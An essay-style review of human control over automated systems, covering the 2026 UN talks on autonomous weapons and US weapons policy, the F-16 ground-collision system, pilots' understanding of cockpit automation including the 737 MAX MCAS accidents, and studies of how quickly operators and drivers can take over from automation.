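The four properties in the last row were added to the draft after December. The ICRC's paper shows them in the July version as requirements for how the weapons operate. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) and a Xinhua story, 谭's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), relay the Washington Post's report of how the safeguards were removed. According to the Xinhua story, American and Russian diplomats rewrote much of the text on the final day, in a closed meeting with the UN cameras off and civil-society observers out of the room. Each of the two delegations brought about ten lawyers, and smaller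 delegations could hardly keep up. The deletions also included a requirement that people review AI-identified targets before a strike.

It is less certain whether the clause on effects that cannot be "anticipated and limited" survived, but some version of it probably did. The July draft had it in paragraph 32. On the evening of adoption, according to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye was still treating that paragraph as one of those that say what states "must" do, and Human Rights Watch doesn't count the clause among the losses. There is less evidence about the limits on targets, duration, area and number of engagements. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, said that the report specifies how people are to exercise control, but he did not go through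 the individual measures.

Removing the requirement for predictability and reliability weakens the part of the text that secured control before use and leaves more to the commander's judgement. Defenders of the shorter text could say, with some justification, that a rule about effects already excludes unpredictable weapons, because a commander cannot anticipate their effects. But developers have to demonstrate predictability and reliability in tests before a state buys the weapon, while commanders have to anticipate its effects when they use it, with whatever information they have been given.

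### The American standard

US policy has followed a similar approach for more than a decade. Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a person to approve each attack. Developers must show by testing that a weapon works as intended in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request further instructions. Senior officials review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but some are exempt, including certain defences against sudden attack.

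The directive deliberately leaves its key word, "appropriate", flexible because a ship's defence against incoming missiles and a drone searching a town call for different arrangements. France uses similar language, although its policy sounds stricter. Arab News' *‘A moral red line’?*, an AFP report, says that France rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons but permits "partially autonomous" ones, under an "appropriate control" that varies with how critical the system is and where it operates. Such a standard can fit many weapons, but an outsider can hardly show that a state has broken it, so its force comes from the tests and reviews attached to it.

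In June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum that ordered an update of the 2023 directive within 90 days, according to 谭. The deadline fell no later than 28 September. By late September the government had not published a new version, so the changes were not publicly known. 谭 also notes that several provisions of the 2023 directive resemble those removed from the UN text, including reliance on human judgement to check autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. If the revision removed them too, the American standard would keep its best-known phrase but lose much of what gives that phrase meaning.

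### Why states disagree about binding limits

Most governments in these talks accept that people should anticipate and control what autonomous weapons do. They disagree about whether a treaty should specify how.

Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law applies fully and that it saw no convincing argument for additional preventive restrictions. It said that these weapons could significantly reduce the harm of war, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. Türkiye put on record that references to control and judgement should not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use, and that the report should not become the basis of a binding treaty. The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to international rules, according to *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report in The Straits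 Times. The United States also wanted flexibility in how humans exercise judgement.

Türkiye's point about constant control is sound, though limited, and the December text would not have required constant control either. There is no benefit in having an officer confirm each movement of a mine-clearing drone or a ship's gun. Russia's claim about reducing harm could also be true of some weapons, since a machine doesn't fire out of fear. But it can only be true of weapons that recognise their targets well, and others cannot check whether a state's weapons do so if that state chooses its own tests and forms of control.

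Supporters of a treaty argue that this is the reason for common rules. Austria warned the same meeting against "a myriad of national approaches" and said that delegations had deleted important paragraphs at the last minute. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch (2026) joined Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots in calling for a one-year mandate to negotiate, arguing that armed forces would otherwise build the weapons into their practice before any rules existed. Their argument is strongest on timing, because limits built into a design cost less than limits imposed on weapons already in service. It is weaker on enforcement, because a state can change a software limit on duration or on the number of engagements overnight, and inspectors would struggle to establish what a weapon's settings had been during an attack.

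The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 and finished early the next morning. It gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a critical account of the last night, Løvold (2026) reports that a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" was on the screen at about two in the morning. By half past three, after Russian objections, the text read "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

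The convention works by consensus, so a majority could not decide the outcome. Anews reports that campaigners counted more than 95 countries speaking in favour of a treaty during the conference. In a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Until at least 2028, limits on these weapons will depend on the existing law of war and the rules each state sets for itself.

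### Acting without the operator's consent

Some engineers argue that once people have proved a machine within firm limits, asking the operator to approve each act makes it less safe. Approval causes delay, and where nobody has time to judge the act, it provides only an appearance of control. In the AFP report, Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Center for Security Policy said that American forces engaged as many as 1,000 targets a day in Iran in 2026, using AI to help find them. That is an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people can share such work, but Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations asked in the same report what supervision would keep them from becoming a "rubber stamp" for the machine's recommendations.

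A good example of a machine that acts without its operator's consent is a safety system in fighter aircraft. Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they lose track of their height or lose consciousness in a hard turn. A warning is useless to an unconscious pilot. In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes over and flies the aircraft away from the ground.

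Its computer repeatedly works out the path the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery began now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. In simplified form, it acts when:

min over t of [z(t) − g(t)] ≤ b

Here z(t) is the aircraft's height at time t along the recovery path, g(t) is the height of the ground beneath it, and b is a safety margin. When the smallest gap between the two heights shrinks to b, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override the system.

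Fighter pilots fly low and dive steeply on purpose, so a system that intervened early would get in their way and they would switch it off. The designers therefore ranked avoiding collisions below doing no harm and not impeding the pilot. The system waits until an alert pilot would normally have pulled up. If the pilot hasn't done so by then, he probably isn't going to. A cockpit recording published in 2016 shows the system recovering the F-16 of a student who had passed out, and the Air Force has credited it with saving more than ten pilots.

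By the investigators' figures for Strasbourg, an automatic recovery begun when their simulated alarm sounded would have left about 11 seconds to spare instead of roughly five. It also would not have depended on whether the crew believed the alarm.

The fighter system succeeds under unusually favourable conditions. Pilots almost never intend to hit the ground, so the system doesn't need to work out what the pilot intends. The hazard is fixed, mapped terrain rather than an opponent that might move or deceive. The right response is nearly always the same, and if the system acts when it shouldn't, the usual result is an unwanted climb. Testers could fly it at real terrain repeatedly, using a safe height to represent the ground when they needed a margin.

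An autonomous weapon that searches for targets meets almost none of these conditions. Its operator's intention depends on who is there, its targets move and hide, and a wrong activation may kill someone. Defence against incoming missiles meets some of them. The operator has little time to deliberate and the intention is clear enough, but firing by mistake can destroy a friendly aircraft, as happened with the Patriot.

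## Whether pilots can tell what the automation will do next

Airline pilots train on one type of aircraft, pass regular checks and then fly it for years, and its autopilot follows rules that the manufacturer has written down. If pilots still cannot predict what their equipment will do, few other operators are likely to do better. Sarter and Woods found situations in which most of their participants could not say what the automation would do. But surveys of working pilots suggest that the automation surprises them only a few times a year, and that these surprises seldom do harm.

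### What Boeing 737 pilots knew

Sarter and Woods began with the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300, a computer that stores the planned route and can fly it. Pilots can type a sequence of waypoints, heights and speeds into a keyboard, or set one target at a time with knobs on a separate panel. In its most automatic vertical mode, called vertical navigation, the system calculates a descent path from the typed plan and begins descending by itself.

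A questionnaire went to 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. They had an average of 944 hours on the aircraft. About two-thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes or features they didn't understand. Only 11% of pilots who had previously flown a similarly automated aircraft reported not understanding some modes or features, compared with 54% of the others, but the first group included only 19 pilots. Pilots with problems to report may also have been more likely to reply, so the percentages are a rough guide at best.

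In one account, a crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but a controller told them to level off at 29,000. They did so without changing the cruising height stored in the computer. The aircraft flew past the point where the display showed the descent beginning, and its speed fell from 280 knots to 190. The pilots then started the descent themselves, and the computer used a rate of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its path.

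Vertical navigation accounted for 63 of the reports, the largest group. Another 54 concerned typed entries that the computer rejected, most often because the airline was running three slightly different versions of the software, which required different formats. Another 28 concerned mode changes the pilots had not commanded. The reports about software versions weaken the premise that pilots deal with fixed rules, since a rule in the manual can still differ between aircraft.

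Sarter also watched ten crews over 15 training sessions as they converted to the aircraft. They mastered the basic operations within the first few sessions. But late in the course, a pilot might correctly describe how the automatic throttle behaves during a normal takeoff and still be unable to work out what it would do if he abandoned the takeoff.

The third study tested this kind of knowledge. Twenty pilots each flew an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator, with an instructor acting as both the other pilot and the air traffic controller. Fourteen had flown automated airliners for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their conversion training. Sarter and Woods built the flight around problems from the survey and, in quiet moments, asked the pilots what they expected or what they would do.

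At least 15 of the 20 pilots had no difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, flying a holding pattern or setting up an instrument landing. The pilots did much worse in less common situations.

| What the pilot had to know | Result |
|---|---|
| To disconnect the automatic throttle when abandoning a takeoff at 40 knots | 4 of 20 said so unprompted |
| The two main mode labels that appear during takeoff | 5 of 20 named both |
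| The height at which the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 of 20 knew it |
| How to leave approach mode once it is following the landing beams | 3 of 20 knew all three ways, and 7 knew none |
| How the aircraft holds its speed on a calculated descent path | 9 of 20 knew |
| The effect of losing the beam that marks the descent slope, above 1,500 feet | 54% were right |
| The effect of losing it below 1,500 feet | 15% were right |

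In the takeoff question, a wrong prediction could make it harder to stop the aircraft. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle keeps pushing the levers towards takeoff power. If a pilot pulls them back at 40 knots without disconnecting the automatic throttle, they will move forward again as he tries to stop. Sixteen pilots left out the disconnection. One of the four who included it thought it was simply standard procedure and didn't know the reason for it.

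Experience helped most with things that pilots do on ordinary flights. None of the 14 experienced pilots had trouble programming an intermediate descent to avoid traffic, whereas five of the six newcomers could not describe how to do it. Experience helped less with other things. Five of the experienced pilots and all six newcomers were unaware of what the autopilot does if the pilot selects too steep a climb. Eight of the 20 pilots, including five experienced ones, engaged approach mode without first lowering the selected altitude and were surprised when the aircraft stayed level.

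These answers measure pilots' knowledge well, but they are a poorer guide to what pilots would do. Listing every way out of a mode is harder than using one, and a pilot who can't name the label for takeoff thrust may still know that the engines will go to full power. Sarter and Woods also chose situations that other pilots had found difficult, so the results don't show how often pilots are wrong in ordinary flying. The answers about approach mode are harder to discount. Besides the seven pilots who knew no way out, another seven named a method that works along with at least one that doesn't. If a controller orders an immediate turn to avoid another aircraft, a pilot who first tries a method that doesn't work may not turn in time.

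Some pilots were unaware of these gaps. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said afterwards. Their working habits help explain why. When asked to join a radio course at low altitude, 93% of the experienced pilots used a simple mode on the panel of knobs, while 83% of the newcomers chose the mode that required typing into the computer. The experienced pilots' choice was better because it was quicker and kept their eyes up. But pilots who avoid a complicated mode also miss the chance to discover that they have misunderstood it.

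### Newer aircraft and the pilots' eyes

The 737-300 belonged to an early generation of automated cockpits, so better designs might have removed the difficulties pilots had with it. Sarter and Woods therefore studied the Airbus A320, whose automation has more authority to act by itself. In a survey published in 1997, they collected A320 pilots' accounts of being surprised by the automation and asked how they monitored the aircraft. They then studied pilots in complete simulated flights and reported the results in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (2000). Mode errors and surprises still occurred, and in more cases pilots intervened late, or not at all, when the aircraft did something they had not asked for. Sarter and Woods thought the cause might be the system's greater independence and the tighter links between its parts.

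That finding left open whether pilots miss a mode change because they don't look at the display or because they look and don't grasp what it implies. Randall Mumaw, then a human-factors specialist at Boeing, tried to find out which with colleagues including Sarter and the psychologist Christopher Wickens. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes their experiment with ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400. The pilots made a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles while equipment recorded where they looked. Controllers changed their runway, altitude and speed, and steered them off the planned route. Three times, the experimenters made the mode display show something false. After landing, the pilots took a test of their mental models.

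The results, published in 2007, supported both explanations. Pilots looked at basic flight information such as speed and altitude far more than at the mode display. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected had engaged, or to notice when the aircraft changed mode by itself. In other cases they looked at the mode label but did not work out what it meant for the flight. *Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) lists this among several studies that found pilots "looking-but-not-seeing".

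The two failures are probably connected. Mumaw calls good monitoring "knowledge-driven", because a pilot who knows a mode is about to change knows when to look for the new label. A pilot with a faulty model has no reason to look at that moment, so misses the evidence that would have corrected the model. If this is right, telling pilots to watch the display more closely won't help much unless they also learn when it is likely to change.

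The false labels are a severe test. Mode displays hardly ever show a mode that isn't active, so pilots reasonably trust them, and failing to spot a false label is better evidence of how pilots pay attention than of danger. An experimenter also sat in the second pilot's seat, where in service a colleague might catch what the first pilot missed. Jarvis (2017) points out in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit* that researchers had mostly studied the pilot who was flying, and recorded the eye movements of both pilots in 17 Boeing 737 crews.

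### Explaining what has already happened

In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe gave pilots an easier task than making predictions under some pressure in a simulator. Pilots read descriptions of events in which working automation had surprised a crew, then explained why each had happened. They already knew the outcome and could write as many explanations as they liked. Of the 202 pilots who took part, 178 gave usable answers. The table shows the share whose explanations for an event were all acceptable.

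| Event | Explanation | Pilots giving only acceptable explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft flies through the radio beam that marks the line to the runway | It was approaching too fast, too close or at too sharp an angle to turn in time | 83% |
| It keeps climbing after the pilot selects a lower altitude | It had already begun to level off at the old one and was not accepting the change | 49% |
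| It does not turn when told to, just after takeoff | The autopilot holds the takeoff track up to a certain height | 48% |
| It ignores a correctly entered change of runway | The change has left a gap in the stored route, so it continues on its last heading | 29% |
| It misses a height restriction during a programmed descent | The calculated path does not work from its actual position, height and speed | 21% |

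Pilots did best on problems that also arise in manual flying. Anyone who has turned too late onto a runway's centre line can understand why an autopilot might do the same. The next two events depend on rules that have no equivalent in manual flying, and the last two depend on calculations that the computer doesn't display.

Neither the pilots' experience nor the source of their training made a measurable difference, although the captains averaged 10,854 flying hours and the first officers 2,418. This fits the simulator results reasonably well. Years of flying give pilots practice with what happens often, but they learn very little from an altitude capture that goes wrong once or twice in a career. Fewer than one in 20 of the pilots said they knew only a small amount about automation.

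The scores probably understate what these pilots knew about their own aircraft, because some of the events might not apply to the type they were flying. Explaining an event in writing also takes more knowledge than handling it in flight. A pilot can respond to a missed height restriction by descending faster, without knowing how the computer went wrong. But the pilots knew the outcome of each event, which should have made it easier to explain, and more than half still gave no acceptable explanation for the last two.

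### How often surprises happen in service

Many pilots misunderstand the automation, but this seems to cause only occasional trouble on ordinary flights. In *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts (2017) surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each has about three surprises a year, and one serious enough to report every one to three years. Fewer than 10% of the events they reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state, such as a wrong speed or height, and only one led to damage.

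The typical pilot in the survey made 28 flights a month, or about 336 a year, which gives one surprise in roughly 112 flights. This is compatible with the poor results in the simulator. Ignoring surprises on ordinary tasks:

surprises per flight = difficult situations per flight × share that pilots mispredict

If pilots mispredict the automation in 70% of difficult situations, those situations need to arise on only one flight in 78 to produce the rate the Dutch pilots reported. A pilot can therefore predict the automation correctly on nearly every flight and still mispredict it in most difficult situations.

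The estimate of one surprise in 112 flights may be too low, because pilots can report only the surprises they notice. In the survey, 89% said they had discovered their most recent surprise themselves, and none said air traffic control had discovered it. The Strasbourg crew apparently never realised that anything was wrong, so they would have had no surprise to report. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, found a different pattern in 234 reports that US airline crews had filed about surprises in 2012. Controllers noticed 63% of the course deviations before the pilots did. In 149 of the cases, the aircraft's speed, height or path had changed substantially without the crew noticing. Crews file such reports mainly when something has gone wrong, so these figures don't describe surprises in general, but they show a kind that a survey relying on pilots' memories would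 miss.

De Boer and Dekker used the Dutch survey to argue that surprises come from complicated systems that are hard to understand, rather than from complacent pilots. Their best evidence is that only 38 of 180 pilots mentioned too much trust in the automation as a cause of their latest surprise, and 25 mentioned poor situation awareness. However, people don't reliably report their own complacency. The argument also relies too heavily on the 63% of events in which pilots named a system malfunction. De Boer and Dekker attribute these reports to a lack of understanding, because aircraft equipment is so reliable. They may well be right about many of these cases, but nobody checked what the equipment had done.

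Pilots who know the automation's rules can still mispredict what the aircraft will do if they make an entry error, such as typing the wrong waypoint. Trippe and Mauro could identify the trigger in 213 of their cases, and 140 of those began with pilots making a mistake in operating the automation. In 73 of the 140, the pilots were trying to carry out an instruction from air traffic control. Often the automation followed what the crew had programmed, which differed from what they thought they had programmed. More than half of the surprises came during arrival and approach, when controllers change plans most and pilots have least time to check their entries.

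Three mostly harmless surprises a year are a nuisance to an individual pilot. An airline with 1,000 such pilots would have about 3,000 a year and nearly 300 undesired aircraft states, or somewhat fewer if both pilots on a flight count the same event. It would depend on its crews to recover almost every time. Crews are good at this and don't always have to take over by hand. In the American reports, 55% of the crews who had been using automation kept using some form of it during the recovery. But 200 pilots recalling their latest surprise are unlikely to describe anything as rare as the loss of Air France 447 over the Atlantic in 2009, and such rare events account for most of the deaths.

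### The function that 737 MAX pilots had not been told about

All these studies assume that the rules were at least available to the pilots, but one rule was unavailable to pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX. A Lion Air aircraft crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both had the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which Boeing added to make the MAX handle like the previous 737. MCAS pushed the nose down by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. On the Lion Air aircraft, a sensor on the left side gave a false reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response.

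According to Barshi, Degani and colleagues, in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, the Lion Air crew did not know that MCAS existed. They could not have predicted that it would start once they raised the flaps, and what they did know about the aircraft was misleading. The autopilot can also move the stabiliser and, if it fails, can drive it too far. In that case the pilot pulls back on the control column, and a switch under the floor stops the motor. Boeing had disabled this switch while MCAS was active, because MCAS was meant to work when the pilot was pulling back. From the pilot's seat, the same action could have either of two results:

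- if the autopilot is pushing the nose down, pulling back stops the stabiliser;
- if MCAS is pushing the nose down, the stabiliser keeps moving.

Nothing in the cockpit showed the pilots which system was responsible, and they could not have worked out the rule with more skill or attention. Barshi and colleagues call this an apparent lack of determinism, because the designer could predict the result exactly but the pilot could not.

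The emergency procedures did not require the crew to predict what MCAS would do. The procedure for a runaway stabiliser relied on pilots recognising movement they had not commanded, whatever its cause, and switching off the electric motor. Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that they would do so within seconds. A separate checklist for unreliable airspeed would have helped them determine which instruments were right and that the aircraft was not about to stall.

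The pilots had to recognise the problem in very difficult conditions. From the moment the nose lifted for takeoff, a stall warning device shook the captain's control column without stopping. Other alerts indicated that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. The captain asked for the airspeed checklist, but the first officer had trouble finding it, and there is no evidence that they completed it. Barshi and colleagues attribute the first officer's difficulties to stress, which is plausible but inferred from a transcript.

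The captain nevertheless kept control for some time by using a thumb switch to turn the stabiliser back after each of 21 activations. He never mentioned this, and may not have been fully aware of how much he was doing it. After he handed over the controls, the first officer did not correct the stabiliser enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea. The captain had found a response that worked but had no explanation for it, so he may not have been able to tell the first officer what to do.

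The Ethiopian crew supposedly knew about MCAS and had been reminded of the procedure for disabling it. They switched off the electric motor but could not turn the stabiliser far enough with the hand wheel at the speed they were flying. The motor was on again shortly before the end of the flight, when MCAS pushed the nose down once more. Knowing the rule evidently didn't give them enough control. The Lion Air accident is poor evidence about whether pilots can learn documented rules, because its crew never had the chance to learn them.

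### Measuring predictions directly

The simulator studies measure what pilots know about selected situations, and the surveys count the surprises they remember. Neither samples what pilots expect on ordinary flights. An airline could sample these expectations fairly cheaply. At a quiet moment, the pilot would tell an observer, or enter on a tablet, which mode, height and speed he expects the aircraft to have five minutes later, and how sure he is. The airline would then compare his answers with the flight recorder data. The confidence rating matters because it separates pilots who know they are unsure, and so can check, from those who are confidently wrong and will not.

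If 500 pilots made ten predictions each and 95% of the 5,000 were right, the margin of error would be about 0.6 percentage points either way, or somewhat more because answers from the same pilot tend to be similar. But if difficult situations arise on only one flight in 78, a sample of 5,000 flights would include only about 64 of them. The airline would have to create more in the simulator checks that pilots already take. Questions about busy approaches would also belong in the simulator, because asking them in real flight could cause an error.

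Eye tracking would help explain the wrong answers. *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study* (Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues, 2021) describes its use in a simulator study that assessed pilots' monitoring before and after training. Eye tracking alone can show that a pilot looked at the mode display, but not that the pilot drew the right conclusion.

If the results showed that today's pilots predict well even in rarely used modes, Sarter and Woods's findings would mostly apply to the equipment and training of the 1990s. If many pilots were confidently wrong about the same few modes, a change of route or a failed sensor could expose a weakness that isn't apparent from the low rate of reported surprises. The airline should also check whether pilots who predict badly have more trouble on real flights. If they don't, noticing a deviation and correcting it in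 time may matter more than foreseeing it.

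## Whether a monitoring operator can take over in time

Pilots who mispredict the automation usually come to no harm, because they see the aircraft do something odd and put it right. That works only if a person who has been watching can notice the trouble, understand it and act before it is too late. Engineers call the return of direct control from machine to person a takeover. It succeeds when:

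t(notice) + t(understand) + t(act) ≤ T

Here T is the time from the first sign of trouble to the last moment when the right action would still work. It may be minutes in an airliner at cruising altitude and two seconds on a city street. Nobody disputes the inequality, but there is disagreement about whether watching a machine, instead of doing its work, lengthens the first two terms enough to make people miss deadlines they would otherwise have met.

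### An adviser that breaks down

In an experiment Endsley and Esin Kiris published in 1995, people worked on a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a decision. The program then failed, and they had to decide alone. The experiment compared five ways of sharing the decision before the failure. People decided unaided, decided with the program's recommendations, approved its choice before it took effect, could only veto its choice, or had no say.

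Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and the amount of awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. They took in the displayed facts about as well as before but had a poorer understanding of what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, since someone who reads a finished choice of route may not work through the material as they would if they had to choose it themselves.

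The experiment measured how slow people were, not whether they were too late. A few extra seconds spent on a route do no damage unless they use up T, and the task had no hazard equivalent to the mountain near Strasbourg. The result is still a problem for the idea that keeping the operator's eyes on the screen is enough, because these people had seen what they needed to see but were still slow.

### The higher the tree

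In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a general version of this finding. The lumberjack effect is named after a saying about trees, that the higher they are, the harder they fall. A higher degree of automation (DOA) should improve performance and reduce workload while the machine works, but make performance worse when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and two other researchers had tested this in 2014 by pooling 18 experiments, including the one by Endsley and Kiris.

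Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the team used rankings. Within each experiment they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by result, and measured the agreement with Kendall's tau. In its simplest form this is:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

An experiment with three degrees of automation has three pairs to compare. If more automation gave a worse result in all three pairs, τ is −1, and if it did so in only two, τ is −0.33.

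| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people reported it | 12 | −0.24 |

All four averages have the predicted sign. Endsley and Kiris's experiment is one of the stronger cases, at −0.84 for both performance after the breakdown and situation awareness.

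These numbers measure how consistently the results point one way, not how large the harm is. An experiment in which full automation added a fifth of a second to people's reactions scores the same as one in which it added a minute, provided both differences were statistically significant. The evidence is also weaker for failures than for routine work. The team used one-sided tests, which count only evidence in the predicted direction, and the results for failures and for situation awareness had p-values of about 0.03 and 0.05. Ordinary two-sided tests would double both, putting them above the usual limit of 0.05.

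The most influential result is that the harm starts when the machine selects the action. In six of the experiments, which compared a machine that only gathers or interprets information with one that also selects the action, τ for routine performance rose to +0.68 and τ for performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. The team therefore advised that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions wherever they may have to take over. This advice is sensible and fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation well. But the −0.90 apparently comes from only two of the six experiments, since the others had no result for a complete breakdown. Dietrich Manzey, one of the four people who pooled the results, had worked on both.

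### Crews who did not fall

All but four of the 18 experiments used students as participants. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same effect among professionals. Eight licensed crews ran test procedures on a nuclear power plant's pressure relief system in a simulator of the whole control room. They worked with a computerised aid at three degrees of automation, and by hand in a fourth condition. In each scenario, a relief valve failed to close.

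Crews handled the stuck valve no worse when the aid did more of the work. Contrary to the theory, their workload did not fall with more automation, and their measured situation awareness rose. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers of complex plants should be cautious about applying a rule derived from simple tasks.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested the rule, because what failed was a valve in the plant, not the aid. An aid that keeps working might well help a crew deal with a failed valve. In their view, a proper test would have had the aid disappear or suggest a wrong step. They also objected that the study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between performance in routine operation and performance during a failure.

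The objection about the valve is a correct reading of the theory but a less convincing defence of its usefulness. Plant operators mostly need to know whether more automation will make them slower to respond when something in the plant goes wrong, and a stuck valve is a fair example of such a fault.

The rise in situation awareness is easier to discount. After each scenario, the crews filled in a questionnaire rating how important different plant measurements had been. As Wickens and colleagues point out, an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open or closed. The crews had also had time by the end of a scenario to work out what had happened, so their answers are weak evidence of what they understood when the valve stuck.

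With eight crews, a comparison between two conditions would often miss any difference smaller than about one standard deviation. Every scenario contained a similar fault, so after the first one the crews had reason to look for another. The operators also reported more trouble with being out of the loop at higher degrees of automation, and Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had given these reports too little weight. They have a point, but Endsley's own review found that people are poor judges of how aware they are, and that must also apply to ratings that fit the theory.

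In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and kept their conclusion that evidence for the effect in complex work is lacking. Wickens and his colleagues consider the question open. The two positions are closer than the tone of the exchange suggests. The nuclear study did not show the effect, but it was too small to rule it out.

### What a laboratory leaves out

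Laboratory experiments may exaggerate how much monitoring impairs an operator's ability to take over. When a machine stops, a licensed operator can rely on years of practice, written procedures, alarms and colleagues, which a student who learned the task an hour ago mostly lacks. Operators also learn the conditions in which a machine tends to fail, such as certain weather. Most experiments schedule failures at random, so participants can learn only how often the machine fails.

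Laboratory experiments may understate how hard it is to take over in time. A typical experiment includes several failures within a session, and people detect the later ones better than the first. At work, an operator may go years before seeing a first failure. Laboratory failures are also usually simple ones in which a function stops, whereas the Lion Air crew faced several conflicting alerts at once.

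Jamieson and Skraaning go further and hold, following the sociologist Charles Perrow, that simple and complex systems differ in kind. They regard the behaviour of complex systems as essentially unpredictable, and would rather derive principles from observing complex work than predict its results from experiments on simple tasks. If they are right, though, their own null result from one nuclear simulator is weak evidence about oil refineries or airliners, and generalises no better than the theory they criticise.

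Professionals have taken part in a few other experiments. In one, from 2005, Metzger and Parasuraman gave 20 experienced air traffic controllers an aid for detecting conflicts between aircraft. The controllers did better with the aid when it worked. When it was unreliable, they tended to do worse than without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. A moderate effect among experts would produce roughly this result, but the result is also compatible with no effect.

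### How long drivers need

Driving studies provide far more data on takeover time. Researchers usually put a driver in a simulator, let the car drive for a while and then sound a request to take over. They measure the time from the request until the driver brakes, steers or switches the automation off. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 such studies. Across 520 experimental conditions, the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, and the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

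Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already done a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or a vibration. They took longer if they had been holding a phone or tablet or doing a visual task other than driving. When the average takeover time was longer, times also varied more between drivers. Weaver and DeLucia's 2022 meta-analysis likewise found that drivers doing another task took over less well.

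At 70 miles per hour, the limit on British motorways, a car covers 31.3 metres every second. In 2.72 seconds it travels:

31.3 × 2.72 ≈ 85 metres

If the driver then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs another 70 metres to stop. For a driver with an average response time, the car therefore has to request a takeover at least 155 metres before it reaches a stationary lorry. A driver who needs six seconds travels 188 metres before touching the brake.

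Simulator studies with urgent takeover requests may make drivers look faster than they are, because participants expect something to happen. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers to resume control at 70 miles per hour with no emergency and no deadline. Drivers typically took about four and a half seconds if they had been monitoring and six if they had been reading, and the slowest took nearly 26 seconds, or about 800 metres of travel. Some of that delay was by choice, since people who see no danger finish what they are reading first. These times are therefore better evidence of how drivers behave when a system lets them take their time than of how fast they could respond.

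UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, allows for drivers who are slow to take over. It covers cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane and let the driver do something else until the car signals them to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car must normally wait ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself. It must keep driving safely during that time, in which it would travel 313 metres at 70 miles per hour.

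None of this helps when the car doesn't ask the driver to take over. In the partial automation now common, the car steers and keeps its distance, but the driver must watch for hazards and intervene unprompted. The difficulty is then t(notice), which takeover experiments have largely removed by sounding an alarm. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), an earlier meta-analysis, found that drivers of automated cars have worse situation awareness than manual drivers when they do other things. It is less clear whether partial automation leads them to do other things. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed findings on workload, though some of the studies it cites recorded a marked increase in glances away from the road.

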